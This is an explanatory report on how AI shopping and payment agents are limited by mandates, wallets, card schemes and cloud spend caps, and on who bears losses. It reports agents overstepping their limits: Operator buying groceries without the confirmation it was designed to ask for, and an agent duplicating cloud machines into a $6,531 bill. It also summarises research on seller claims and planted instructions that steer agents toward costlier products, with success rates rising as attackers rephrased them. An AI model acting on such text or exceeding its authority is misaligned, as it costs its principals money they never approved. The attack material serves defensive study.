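However, the merchant performs this check, and a publisher promoting an $80 upgrade has little incentive to perform it well. If the publisher accepts the premium order anyway, the credential provider sees the right payee and an acceptable amount, but not the basket, which AP2 hides from the payment firms to protect the customer's privacy. The signed mandates would help the company prove the mismatch in a dispute, after it had paid.

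None of AP2's ten conditions covers the delivery address, so the mandates would not stop a propane order to the wrong house while the principal is away. A user who was present could notice the mistake if the trusted surface showed the address. The conditions are also optional. A signed open mandate that sets a $200 maximum but doesn't specify payees, merchants or items limits only the amount, as an ordinary spending limit does.

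### Budgets need a memory

The credential provider can enforce a $200 per-payment maximum just by comparing the payment amount with the limit. A $1,000 budget is harder to enforce because the provider must keep a running total for that mandate and atomically reserve the money for each payment.

AP2's description of the budget condition doesn't make any one party responsible for tracking total spending. If a user permits payment methods from two credential providers, and each provider counts only the payments it handles, the agent could spend the full $1,000 budget through each. A processor sees even less of the spending, since two merchants may use different processors.

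AP2 has no condition for a weekly or monthly budget. A monthly recurrence with a $200 maximum allows one payment of up to $200 each month, or up to $2,400 over 12 payments. A user who wants the agent to spend $200 a month across several small purchases would need a new kind of condition. Anyone may define one, but existing merchants and credential providers would refuse it until they updated their software. Refusing it is the safe response, but it gives users a reason to choose looser conditions that work everywhere.

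The specification also has clear errors. It requires amount ranges in whole cents, and the sneaker mandate correctly writes $200 as 20000. But another example of the same condition gives the maximum as 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars, and the example budget is 1000.00. If a shopping agent wrote a $1,000 budget in cents and the credential provider read it in dollars, the budget would become $100,000. *AP2 Mandates*, part of the documentation for the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that works with AP2, also notes that AP2 version 0.2 contradicts itself about which kinds of signature merchants may use. Such errors are common in early specifications and easy to fix, but a spending limit doesn't work reliably if two firms read the amount differently.

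### Using the same mandate twice

The sneaker mandate has neither a budget nor a recurrence condition, so the $200 maximum applies to each payment separately. Within the hour, a hijacked agent could order ten more pairs from the same shop, signing a new closed mandate for $199 each time, and spend another $1,990. Each order would meet the sneaker mandate's conditions on payee, price, product and expiry time.

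AP2 relies on the shopping agent to prevent double purchases, even though the agent is the one participant AP2's designers expect attackers to hijack. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not use it again until it receives a signed receipt rejecting the first attempt. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to.

AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests keeping the agent's private key behind deterministic code that checks each closed mandate before signing it. The language model could then request a second signature but could not produce one. This would work well against prompt injection if the code is correct. However, the merchant and the credential provider cannot see whether the agent's developer has set this up, and it offers no protection against a dishonest developer.

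The sample would be safer if the mandate itself also set a $200 budget and a recurrence limit of one payment, rather than relying on the rule for shopping agents alone. A second $199 order would bring the total to $398, and the credential provider would have to refuse it, provided it kept track of earlier payments.

The reuse rule can also block an honest agent. If the first attempt gets no reply, the agent has no rejection receipt, so it isn't allowed to try again. Zhu and Wang made the same cautious choice for budgets, where a timeout never frees reserved money.

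AP2 also leaves delegation between agents out of scope. Suppose a travel agent holds a mandate for $500 and wants a specialist agent to book a $200 hotel. The specification has no standard way for the travel agent to give the specialist a smaller mandate that the hotel would recognise. Either the travel agent has to make the payment itself, or the user has to sign a separate mandate for the specialist. Sharing the private key would let the specialist use the whole $500 mandate.

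### Payment inside a web request

AP2 deals with permission and leaves the transfer of money to other systems. x402, which the crypto exchange Coinbase released in 2025, handles the transfer. It is named after status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s but websites hardly ever used.

*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes the basic exchange. An agent asks a server for something, such as a weather forecast. The server replies with a price, the token it accepts and the address to pay. The agent repeats the request with a payment or proof of payment attached, and the server sends the forecast. In some versions the agent only signs an approval, and another firm, called a facilitator, submits the transfer to the blockchain and may cover the transaction fee. Cloudflare's scheme for charging agents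 follows the same pattern.

The seller sets the terms, and nothing in this exchange limits how often the agent pays. An agent stuck in a loop that makes five one-cent requests a second would spend $180 in an hour. The wallet or the software that signs the payments has to impose any limit.

Payment and delivery are also separate, so a server can take the money and return nothing or a useless answer. An agent that loses one cent on a forecast can simply stop using that seller, but that is little remedy for losing $40 on a report.

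The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, is similar to x402. Zhang and colleagues class both as systems in which the service specifies the payment. In both, they write, the agent sends a request, the service replies with a price, and the agent sends a paid request. The principal still has to limit the agent's total spending, because a standard way to quote a price does not set that limit.

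Settling each tiny payment on a blockchain can be slow and cost more than the item. Zhang and colleagues describe an alternative, which they associate with Tempo among others. The agent and the seller exchange signed updates of what the agent owes and settle later in one transaction. In a common version, the agent locks up a deposit, say $5, and then buys 1,000 lookups at a fifth of a cent each. The seller collects $2 at the end and the agent gets $3 back. The deposit caps what the seller can collect at $5, but an agent free to open deposits with other sellers has no overall cap.

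AP2 and x402 can work together, and AP2's developers provide a sample in which an agent pays through x402 while the user is away. Whether the mandate is enforced depends on who holds the wallet key. If the credential provider holds it, the provider can refuse to pay until it has checked the mandate. But if the agent holds it, the agent can ignore the mandate and send the tokens anywhere, because the blockchain checks only the signature on the transfer.

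### Wallets that enforce limits in code

A programmable wallet removes that freedom. It holds the tokens in a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain and releases them only if its conditions are met. Zhang and colleagues describe ERC-4337, an Ethereum standard for such wallets, in which the wallet's own code checks each request before the transfer goes ahead.

Suppose a principal puts $2,000 into a programmable wallet and gives the agent its own key. The contract lets that key send up to $50 a day to three listed addresses. When the agent requests $30 for one of them, the contract checks the signature, the address and the day's total, then sends the money and records the new total in a single step. If the agent requests another $30 that day, the contract rejects the request. Because the blockchain processes requests one after another, the contract cannot approve two of them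 against the same total. The wallet keeps the running total that an AP2 budget needs, and the agent cannot get around the limit by using a different credential provider or processor.

A simpler method is an allowance, in which the owner authorises the agent's address to spend up to, say, $100 of a particular token. The token's contract enforces the limit. The agent can usually send the money to anyone, however, so an allowance caps the owner's loss but does little to limit what the agent can do with the money.

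Even an elaborate wallet has much less information about a purchase than an AP2 merchant does. The contract processes tokens and addresses, which don't show whether $30 bought a database lookup or a fake invoice template. If one of the three permitted addresses belongs to a marketplace or an exchange, the agent could use it to get around the restriction, as it could with a gift card. The principal also has to keep the owner's key away from the agent, since whoever holds it can usually change the rules. If the contract has a bug, the principal may have nobody to appeal to.

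### What the card networks are adding

Issuers on card networks can already decline or reverse a payment, but they can't see what the customer told the agent to do.

Mastercard's Agent Pay lets agents pay with card tokens that limit the agent's authority. Zhang and colleagues object that the network still authorises every payment separately, which suits household shopping better than a program making thousands of small purchases.

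Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, a format for proving what a user authorised, and gave it to the FIDO Alliance along with AP2. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that communicates consent and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. A Verifiable Intent record links the user to a cryptographic key and includes the limits on the agent. Each party can be shown a different part of the record, so a merchant might see the products while the issuer sees the amount. The issuer could check a payment against the user's own instructions without relying on the agent developer's logs.

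That would change step 4 of an ordinary card payment, where the issuer now sees little more than an amount, a merchant and a category code. The change depends on everyone in the chain passing the record along. EMVCo, the standards body that the large card networks own jointly, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let the parties to a card payment see information about what the consumer authorised, which they do not routinely exchange today.

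Having many competing schemes is a problem because even a tight mandate is of little use at a shop whose software can't read it. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports on one attempt to make the schemes work together. Until it succeeds, a principal who wants an agent to shop widely may have to give it an ordinary card number as a fallback, which the agent can use without any mandate.

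### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Where the limit is enforced | What it can express | Can the payment be reversed? | What identity it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP2 | At the credential provider and network for payment terms, and at the merchant for products | Payee, instrument, amount, date, recurrence, budget, merchant and products | Depends on the payment method; the mandates can serve as evidence | A user credential or agent provider that the other parties trust, and a key for the agent |
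| Card-network schemes | At the network and the issuer | Limits attached to a token or card; Verifiable Intent adds the user's instructions | Often, through a card dispute | A cardholder whom the issuer has identified, and increasingly a registered agent |
| x402 | Outside the protocol, in the wallet or the agent's software | The price, token and recipient of one request | With stablecoins, normally only if the seller agrees | Control of a funded wallet, unless the seller asks for more |
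| Machine Payments Protocol | As with x402, outside the exchange of price and payment | The seller's payment terms | Depends on the payment method | Depends on the payment method and the seller |
| Programmable wallet | In the wallet's contract, before the tokens move | Amounts, recipients, running totals and time limits, but not products | Normally only if the recipient agrees | A key for the owner and a separate one for the agent |

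A principal can use different payment methods for different purchases. For a propane refill, an AP2 mandate backed by a card would fit best, because the household could name the product and dispute the charge if nothing arrived. For an agent that buys thousands of data lookups from strangers, a programmable wallet holding $20 and paying through x402 makes more sense, because nobody will dispute a one-cent charge and the wallet's contract will count the payments without anyone's cooperation.

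AP2 allows finer limits than the others, but they hold only if the merchant follows the protocol and the agent has no other way to pay. The wallet's limits hold even if every seller is dishonest, although a dishonest seller on the list can still take everything the limits allow. An attacker who hijacks the agent may be able to misuse the money without breaking either kind of limit. For example, the sneaker mandate would allow a $199 payment for a pair that another shop sells for $120, with every signature valid.

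## Payments within the limits that the principal did not want

The $199 sneakers that another shop sells for $120 would pass every check, but the principal would have refused them. Let *A* be the set of payments that the rules allow, and *W* the set that the principal would approve after seeing the whole order and the facts available at the time. A coat that unexpectedly goes on sale the day after purchase is still in *W*. Spending controls test only whether a payment is in *A*. Payments in *A* but outside *W* are authorised but unintended.

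Suppose a company asks its AI agent to buy 20 standard software licences, and the agent buys 15 premium ones instead. The agent may have misread the request, been persuaded by the publisher's sales page that premium was the better buy, or followed instructions that someone had planted on the page. The charge is $1,200 in each case, so the company can't tell from the payment record which of these happened. A defence against one cause may not prevent the others.

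### Misread instructions

In February 2025, a *Washington Post* journalist asked Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". The journalist had logged it in to grocery delivery services so it could search, but had not thought about the credit cards saved there. According to the column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order. It switched to Instacart and, while the journalist was away from the computer, bought a dozen for $13.19. Fees and a tip added $18.24. The AI Incident Database's *Operator* page gives the total as $31.43, though Operator reported $19.68.

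OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase. The company told the journalist that Operator had made a mistake, and that it was examining why the agent occasionally failed to ask. This suggests that the safeguard depended on the model to trigger it, like a spending limit written only in an agent's instructions. A $50 cap or a card restricted to grocery shops would have allowed the purchase, but removing the saved cards would have prevented it without affecting the search.

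Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, uses an invented example to show why such purchases are hard to dispute. A user tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, the agent company's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment firm's records show the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task. The shop may have accepted an access token that the user approved weeks earlier for general shopping.

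Luitel proposes turning each request into a signed rule, which the user approves and the shop checks before taking payment. For the shirt, the rule would allow 15 minutes of searching and no purchase. "Do not buy" is a spending cap of zero, so it is about the easiest instruction to enforce, as long as it reaches whoever approves the payment. An instruction to buy the cheapest option is much harder to enforce, because someone has to compare the offers.

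### Sellers who steer the agent

Microsoft researchers have studied how well agents compare offers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 and 300. Each customer wanted one to three items, such as dishes from a Mexican restaurant, and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The researchers scored each purchase as

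*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is what the customer would gain from having the whole request met, *F* is 1 if the purchase meets it and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price. They set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, *V* is $40. A suitable restaurant charging $22 gives the customer a score of $18, while one without the outdoor seating gives −$15 if it charges $15. A $25 cap allows both purchases, because it limits *P* and has no effect on *F*. Choosing the wrong restaurant leaves the customer $33 worse off than choosing the right one, which is more than the cap.

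The agents tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely chose the third. The most balanced result came from GPT-4.1, which chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when hiring contractors. Taking the first offer doesn't hurt the customer if the offers are equally good, but it lets a worse seller win by replying faster. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total score in the larger restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

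Some businesses also made false claims about awards or popularity, or alarming claims about competitors. These claims had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid more to businesses that made them. All these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

Newer tests show that the weakness persisted after those models. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested AP2's sample software. In 90 scenarios, a seller's product text included a false statement about stock or about which product had replaced which. The statement made the more expensive of two suitable products look like the sensible choice, without giving the agent any instruction.

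The agent recommended the more expensive product in 73.3% of the scenarios with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 41.1% with GPT-5.5 and 1.2% with Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 typically treated the statement as something to check with the seller. Greater capability didn't reliably help, since the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro still recommended the more expensive product 67.1% of the time. The tests did not include the strongest models on sale in late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, but the result for Opus 5 suggests that training can largely remove this weakness.

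The agent's response also depended on how the text reached it. Google's consumer assistant recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials when the researchers pasted one such statement into the chat, but the more expensive one in all 12 trials when it read the same statement on a web page. It never recommended the more expensive product after reading a page without the statement. The samples are small, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance. The result is relevant to shopping agents because they get most of their product information from web pages.

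The user's approval offers limited protection here. The tested AP2 agent is meant for a user who is present and confirms the basket, but a user who sees a suitable product at its real price has no reason to object unless the screen also shows the cheaper one.

### Planted instructions

Planted text, unlike a sales claim, tells the agent what to do. The *Wall Street Journal* reporters who emptied the newsroom vending machine used a similar method when they forged a decision by the company's board. In Bansal and colleagues' market, GPT-4o and the two small open models often sent every payment to the business that had planted text disguised as system instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most sales claims, but in the restaurant market it made an average of 1.6 out of a possible three payments to the business with the strongest planted text.

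*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) describes the first published attack of this kind on an AP2 shopping agent. The researchers asked an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash for outdoor basketball shoes, ten times with ordinary product descriptions and ten times with an instruction hidden in one of the descriptions. The agent ranked the attacker's product first in all ten trials with the hidden instruction and in none of the ordinary ones. In six of those ten, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. The mandates remained valid. The study covers only one task and one model, so it does not show how often the attack would work elsewhere.

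Attackers can also succeed more often by improving their wording. Louck and colleagues tried to make an agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alter the basket, for example by adding an item or changing a price. Over three rounds, they raised their success rate from 14% to 34% and then 56% by changing only the phrasing. The success rate of separate attempts to make the agent look up another user's payment details rose from 32% to 90%. A low success rate in a single round of testing is therefore weak evidence of safety.

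In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) looked at AP2 more broadly. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one configuration of the protocol. Because they found no complete public AP2 system, they built their own and demonstrated five attacks that together covered all eight. They assumed that nobody could forge a signature, but an attacker who can influence what the agent reads doesn't need to forge one, because the agent will help produce a valid mandate for the wrong purchase.

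### Which defences address which cause

*SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on attacking and defending agents that handle money. It compares ways of protecting an agent's decisions, including filtering incoming text, giving the principal's instructions priority over anything the agent reads, checking proposed actions against a policy, and asking several models independently. It rates the policy check as the most robust single defence and concludes that no existing payment protocol covers all the threats it lists.

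Their survey is about attacks and has little on honest misunderstandings. The table applies its defences, plus human approval, to all three causes.

| Defence | Agent misreads the request | Seller steers the agent | Planted text redirects it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering incoming text | No help | Little, because a false claim can look like an ordinary description | Stops some attacks |
| Giving the principal's instructions priority | No help | Little, because the claim contains no order to ignore | Stops many attacks |
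| Checking the payment against fixed rules | Stops errors that break a rule | Stops purchases that break a rule | Stops purchases that break a rule |
| Asking several models | Helps if they don't all misread it | Helps if one of them checks the claim | Helps if the text doesn't fool them all |
| Asking a person | Helps if the order shows the mistake | Helps mainly if the person sees the alternatives | Helps if the order shows the change |

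To measure how much fixed rules stop, Louck and colleagues applied two of AP2's conditions to successful manipulations collected from 27 models. A list of permitted payees blocked all 634 attempts to send the money elsewhere. A price limit equal to the displayed price of $349 blocked all 534 attempts to charge $401.35. But the price limit allowed all 597 unwanted extras, because they left the total unchanged. It stopped a switch to a more expensive product only if the principal had set the limit tightly. AP2's sample agent for users who are present sets neither condition.

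The researchers therefore added checks that compare the basket with what the shop displayed. These catch the unwanted extras, but they rejected none of 68 baskets in which a false claim had changed the agent's choice, because each contained a real product at its displayed price. A further rule requires the user's confirmation whenever the agent chooses a product more expensive than the cheapest one that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 baskets. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate requests for a premium product, but none of the eight in which the user had stated a budget.

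Louck and colleagues recommend stating a budget, and write that this removes needless questions without reducing protection. The claim about protection seems wrong for manipulation within the budget. If a user allows $200 for sneakers, the rule treats the whole $200 as approved, so a $199 pair prompts no question even if a $120 pair would have done. The budget therefore recreates the gap between *A* and *W*.

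### Who bears the loss in the United States

American law protects bank customers well against thieves. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E, a customer who loses a debit card owes at most $50 for unauthorised transfers if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the loss. Reporting later raises the maximum to $500 (Benton, 2025, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*). If the customer waits more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorised transfer, they can owe the full amount of later ones that an earlier report would have prevented.

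A purchase by the customer's own agent may not count as unauthorised. Bankers Compliance's *Regulation E* quotes an exception for transfers by a person the customer gave the card or other means of access to, unless the customer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. Under the regulation's official commentary, the customer is fully liable if a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority the customer gave them.

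Software complicates this, because the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. A customer who argues that the exception therefore cannot cover an AI agent would probably still lose. An unauthorised transfer must also come from a "person other than the consumer", so the agent's purchase would look like the customer's own. If the "person" is instead the company running the agent, the customer probably loses because they gave that company access and the exception applies. A customer whose agent was hijacked has a better case, since the attacker is a person to whom the customer never gave access.

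Lawyers disagree about how clear the law is here. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, treats disputes between customers and banks as largely settled in the banks' favour. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) calls the position unclear under both the debit and the credit card rules, even though the banks it represents would benefit from Goodwin's reading. Another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), warns that banks may have to cover losses from agents' mistakes, because Regulation E also covers "incorrect" transfers. That argument looks weak where the bank sent the exact amount it was told to send to the recipient it was told to pay.

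Credit cards give customers more ways to contest a payment. Regulation Z limits a customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but treats a charge as authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". That probably includes an agent holding the card with the customer's consent. The customer can still dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects some customers to use this right when they simply dislike what the agent chose, and notes that the merchant usually bears the loss.

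Businesses have less protection for bank transfers. Under state commercial law, an unauthorised payment order generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. A hijacked agent that passes this procedure can leave its company with the whole loss. The consumer rules may not cover stablecoin payments at all.

The customer could instead seek the money from the company that provides the agent. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight that meets every stated condition but allows one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The customer can argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable, and the company can argue that nobody stated that condition. Courts would have to decide such cases one by one. Few people will sue over a $31 grocery order, and the Consumer Bankers Association notes that many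 providers' terms prevent customers from joining a class action.

Regulators had done little to settle these questions by late 2026. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents under either regulation as of November. Luitel describes a Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act of July 2026, that would require certain agents to keep real-time records of their actions. The bill would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for proving that a user gave an agent authority. The institute's February draft on agent identity starts with agents inside organisations and leaves consumer agents for later.

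American Express went further than the law requires. *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (Kubinec, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the company promised to protect cardholders from erroneous purchases by agents registered with it. The company authenticates the cardholder and gives payment credentials only to verified agents. It expects agents to make fewer mistakes over time, and hopes that confident customers will spend more through its network. The promise would not cover an unregistered browser agent using a saved card, as Operator did. It is also unclear whether a steered purchase is "erroneous" when the agent bought the product it had selected.

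### What refunds can and cannot limit

A refund reduces the principal's loss below the cap, but only if the principal notices the problem. Suppose steering adds $10 to each of 100 purchases a year. If the household notices the overcharge on 30 purchases and recovers it on 24, it gets back $240 and loses $760. People notice a charge for eggs they never ordered much more readily than overpaying for shoes they wanted.

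Refunds also mostly move the loss to someone else. This can still prevent harm, because merchants and issuers that pay for agents' mistakes have a reason to prevent them. Merchants with many disputed charges can lose their payment processor, so they may refuse agents or show their terms more clearly. Goodwin adds that banks may restrict or forbid agents' use of their cards. Unlike a refund alone, such refusals limit what an agent can do with money.

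Refunds and spending caps don't cover harm to people outside the purchase. In the fake-invoice example, refunding the hijacked agent's $20 purchase would not compensate the customer who lost $40,000.

Refunds can let an agent buy more than its spending cap would otherwise allow. Suppose an agent with a $500 limit spends it all on computing time, uses the time, and then persuades the seller to refund the money. If the ledger adds refunds back to the available budget, the agent can spend another $500.

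## Credit, leverage and contracts that exceed the cash budget

An agent that never breaks its spending cap can still cost its principal far more than the cap, because it can promise money as well as pay it. The principal's exposure is everything it may have to pay because of the agent:

exposure = cash paid + approved charges not yet settled + promised future payments + contingent liabilities + losses on borrowed positions

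A contingent liability is a sum that the principal will owe only if a particular event occurs. A charge for damaging rented equipment is one example. Losses on a leveraged position count as contingent liabilities only to the extent that they exceed the deposit, because the deposit is already counted as cash paid.

A cap on payments limits cash paid and, if the ledger also counts approved charges, the sum of the first two terms. It does not limit the other three, because the debt arises before anyone asks for payment. If the issuer declines the charge when a bill comes due, the principal still owes the seller.

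### Card charges that grow after approval

Even the first two terms can exceed the cap slightly, because card-network rules let some merchants collect more than the issuer approved. Airwallex, a payments company that provides cards, lists the margins in *Handle Overcaptures*. Restaurants, bars, taxis and hairdressers may collect up to 20% more, hotels 15%, and car rental firms 15% or $75, whichever is greater. Most online purchases that the cardholder starts have a 15% margin, so $5,000 of approved online orders could settle at $5,750. To keep the settled total below $5,000, the principal would have to set the limit at about $4,340.

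Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* documents other gaps. An American fuel pump first requests $1, and Stripe then holds $100 by default because the final amount is still unknown. A merchant may collect an approved charge even after the approval has expired and Stripe has released the money. Stripe also permits recurring charges on expired cards, so a principal who lets an agent's card expire may keep paying for the agent's subscriptions. The principal has to cancel the card to stop new charges.

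A card funded in advance can go into debt. Airwallex warns that a charge above the approved amount can leave a negative balance, and Procurify's *Spending card (negative balance)* attributes negative balances to force posts, including some that merchants make after the card is declined. Some cards are designed to allow debt. In a private trial, Stripe lets businesses run a negative balance and pay it off after the charges arrive, usually a day after approval. These overruns are small for most online purchases, and a principal can allow for them by setting a lower limit.

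### Bills that arrive after use

Post-paid services can produce much larger overruns. An agent with access to a cloud account can start a machine without paying, and the provider bills for the usage later. The access key is in effect a line of credit with one seller, even if the principal never thought of it as a way to pay.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports a May 2026 case documented by the network engineer Lan Tian. An operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist computer network. The agent rented five machines with 48 virtual processors each, along with other services, then repeatedly re-ran its setup instructions, duplicating everything. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later agreed to accept $1,894. Community members estimated that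 a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

A card with a $500 limit would have declined the charge, but the operator would still have owed AWS the money. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed", although a better agent with the same access could run up the same bill for a different reason.

InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that usually paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was experimenting with a chatbot that it expected to cost under $100. Attackers stole the agency's access keys and used $14,000 worth of Claude in a day. The thieves could use the keys to provide a service that people will buy, without running any machines of their own.

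Large companies miss such bills too. Amazon spent $1.8 million using Claude to match author records with products in its shop, according to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, which follows a report in the *Financial Times*. The job went 860% over budget, which implies a budget of roughly $190,000. Nobody noticed for five months, and the project failed. Amazon called such cases isolated. This was perhaps closer to a badly configured batch job than to an agent choosing its own purchases, but the bill grew in the same way, as software kept using a metered service without anyone being asked to approve a payment.

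Many providers offer "budgets" that only send alerts. AWS typically updates its budget data every 8 to 12 hours and warns that costs may pass the threshold before the customer is notified. At the DN42 agent's average rate of about $272 an hour, a 12-hour gap between updates would allow nearly $3,300 in spending. Customers can attach an automatic action to a budget, such as blocking new machines, but the action relies on the same delayed data.

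Providers have begun to add hard limits:

| Control | What happens at the limit | What the customer may still owe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWS Budgets | An alert, or an action the customer has set up | Usage before and after the alert |
| AWS spend limit | AWS pauses the whole project | Tax |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Google pauses new use of one service in one project | Requests already running, usage not yet counted, and continuing charges for machines and storage |
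| OpenAI spend alert | A notification | All further usage |
| OpenAI hard limit | OpenAI refuses further requests | A small amount of extra usage |

Only a limited number of customers can use the new AWS spend limit, which AWS designed mainly for experiments. If a customer does nothing for 90 days after a project pauses, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. A limit this strict can hurt an honest user who underestimates a month's costs.

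Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists only four eligible services, two for AI models and two for running code on demand. The list excludes ordinary rented machines, which made up much of the DN42 bill. The cap also lifts automatically at the start of each month. If someone lifts it earlier, it won't trigger again that month unless they raise the amount, so the agent should not have permission to change the cap.

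OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts from hard limits, but OpenAI's documentation has not always done so accurately. In the forum thread *Project limits not being respected*, a customer reports that OpenAI's support staff confirmed that project limits had become notifications only, while the documentation still described them as hard. Before giving an agent access, a principal can test a limit by setting it to a few dollars and checking whether the service stops when spending reaches it.

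### Subscriptions, leases and invoices

A 12-month contract at $2,000 a month commits the principal to $24,000, but only $2,000 leaves the account in the first month. A lease, such as the three-year one on Andon Labs' shop, works the same way over a longer period. An invoice payable in 30 days creates a debt today but no payment request until next month, so an agent could order from ten suppliers before its ledger recorded anything.

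Contracts also contain promises to pay if a particular event occurs. A subscriber may owe a cancellation fee, and a business customer may agree to cover the seller's losses if somebody sues over how the customer used the product. Promises to cover losses often have no stated maximum. If an agent accepts one without a maximum, nobody can enter an upper limit for that contract in the exposure ledger, however small the subscription fee.

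Exposure is the amount that might become payable, and the principal will usually pay less. In many legal systems, a seller who could resell a cancelled service cannot also collect the whole price. The principal's loss may be smaller still if it gets something useful for its money.

### Margin, derivatives and flash loans

When an agent trades on margin, it puts down a deposit and borrows the rest of the position's value. With a deposit *D* and leverage *L*, it controls a position worth *L* × *D*. If the price then falls by a fraction *r*,

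loss = *L* × *D* × *r*

At leverage *L*, the loss equals the deposit when the position's value falls by a fraction 1/*L*. At five times leverage, a $2,000 deposit controls a $10,000 position, so a 20% fall wipes out the deposit. A 30% fall costs $3,000, so the principal may lose the deposit and owe another $1,000.

Brokers try to close a position before losses exceed the deposit, but a price can jump overnight or fall faster than anyone can sell. Some brokers promise not to collect more than the deposit. American rules generally require people buying shares on credit to deposit at least half the price, so five times leverage is more typical of futures, currencies and crypto.

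Derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, can create losses with no fixed maximum. Suppose an agent receives $200 for selling someone the right to buy 100 shares at $50 each. If the shares rise to $90, the agent's principal must sell shares worth $9,000 for $5,000, a loss of $4,000 before counting the $200. Under a simple spending cap, the original sale would count as income.

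A flash loan is a blockchain loan that the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. In that transaction, an agent could borrow $1 million in tokens, buy another token on one exchange, sell it on a second for $1,001,500, repay the loan plus a $500 fee, and keep $1,000. If it could not repay, the blockchain would cancel every step, including the loan, so the lender needs no deposit or credit check. A failed attempt costs the borrower little more than the network's fee.

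Flash loans barely increase the principal's exposure, but they can let an agent do far more than its own funds would allow. In April 2022, an attacker used them to get enough votes in Beanstalk, a stablecoin project, to approve transferring its funds out, and the project lost about $180 million. A wallet limit that counted only the change in the agent's own balance would have registered very little. A list of permitted addresses would be a better defence, because the wallet could block transactions with the lender.

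### When an unauthorised promise binds the principal

If a principal tells its agent never to sign a contract and the agent signs one, the agent acts without actual authority. Under the law of agency, actual authority covers what the principal has told a representative they may do, including whatever that reasonably implies.

The principal may still be bound if the agent had apparent authority, meaning that something the principal said or did led the other side to reasonably believe the agent had permission. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the distinction to a shop's chatbot that gave a customer a discount code without permission. A court would ask what the business had led customers to believe the chatbot could do. No court applied the test in this case, because the owner cancelled the order and refunded the customer's deposit.

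For a buying agent, the test turns on three facts:

1. **The principal's conduct.** Giving the agent a company email address, registering it as a buyer or paying for its earlier orders could all suggest authority. The agent's own claim to have authority is not enough.
2. **Whether the belief was reasonable.** A supplier could reasonably expect a purchasing agent to order printing, but not to sell the company's headquarters.
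3. **What the seller knew.** A private instruction does not protect the principal from a seller who never heard of it.

If a principal learns of the contract and keeps using the service, that may also count as approval, even if the agent had no authority when it made the contract.

These rules apply to software only by analogy. If a court instead treats the agent as the principal's tool, as UETA's comments do, a secret instruction probably helps the principal even less. The principal could still argue that the contract was a mistake, especially if the seller must have realised that something had gone wrong.

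*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a February 2024 decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the usual example in this debate. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, although another page on the airline's website contradicted this. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said, but the tribunal said the chatbot was part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

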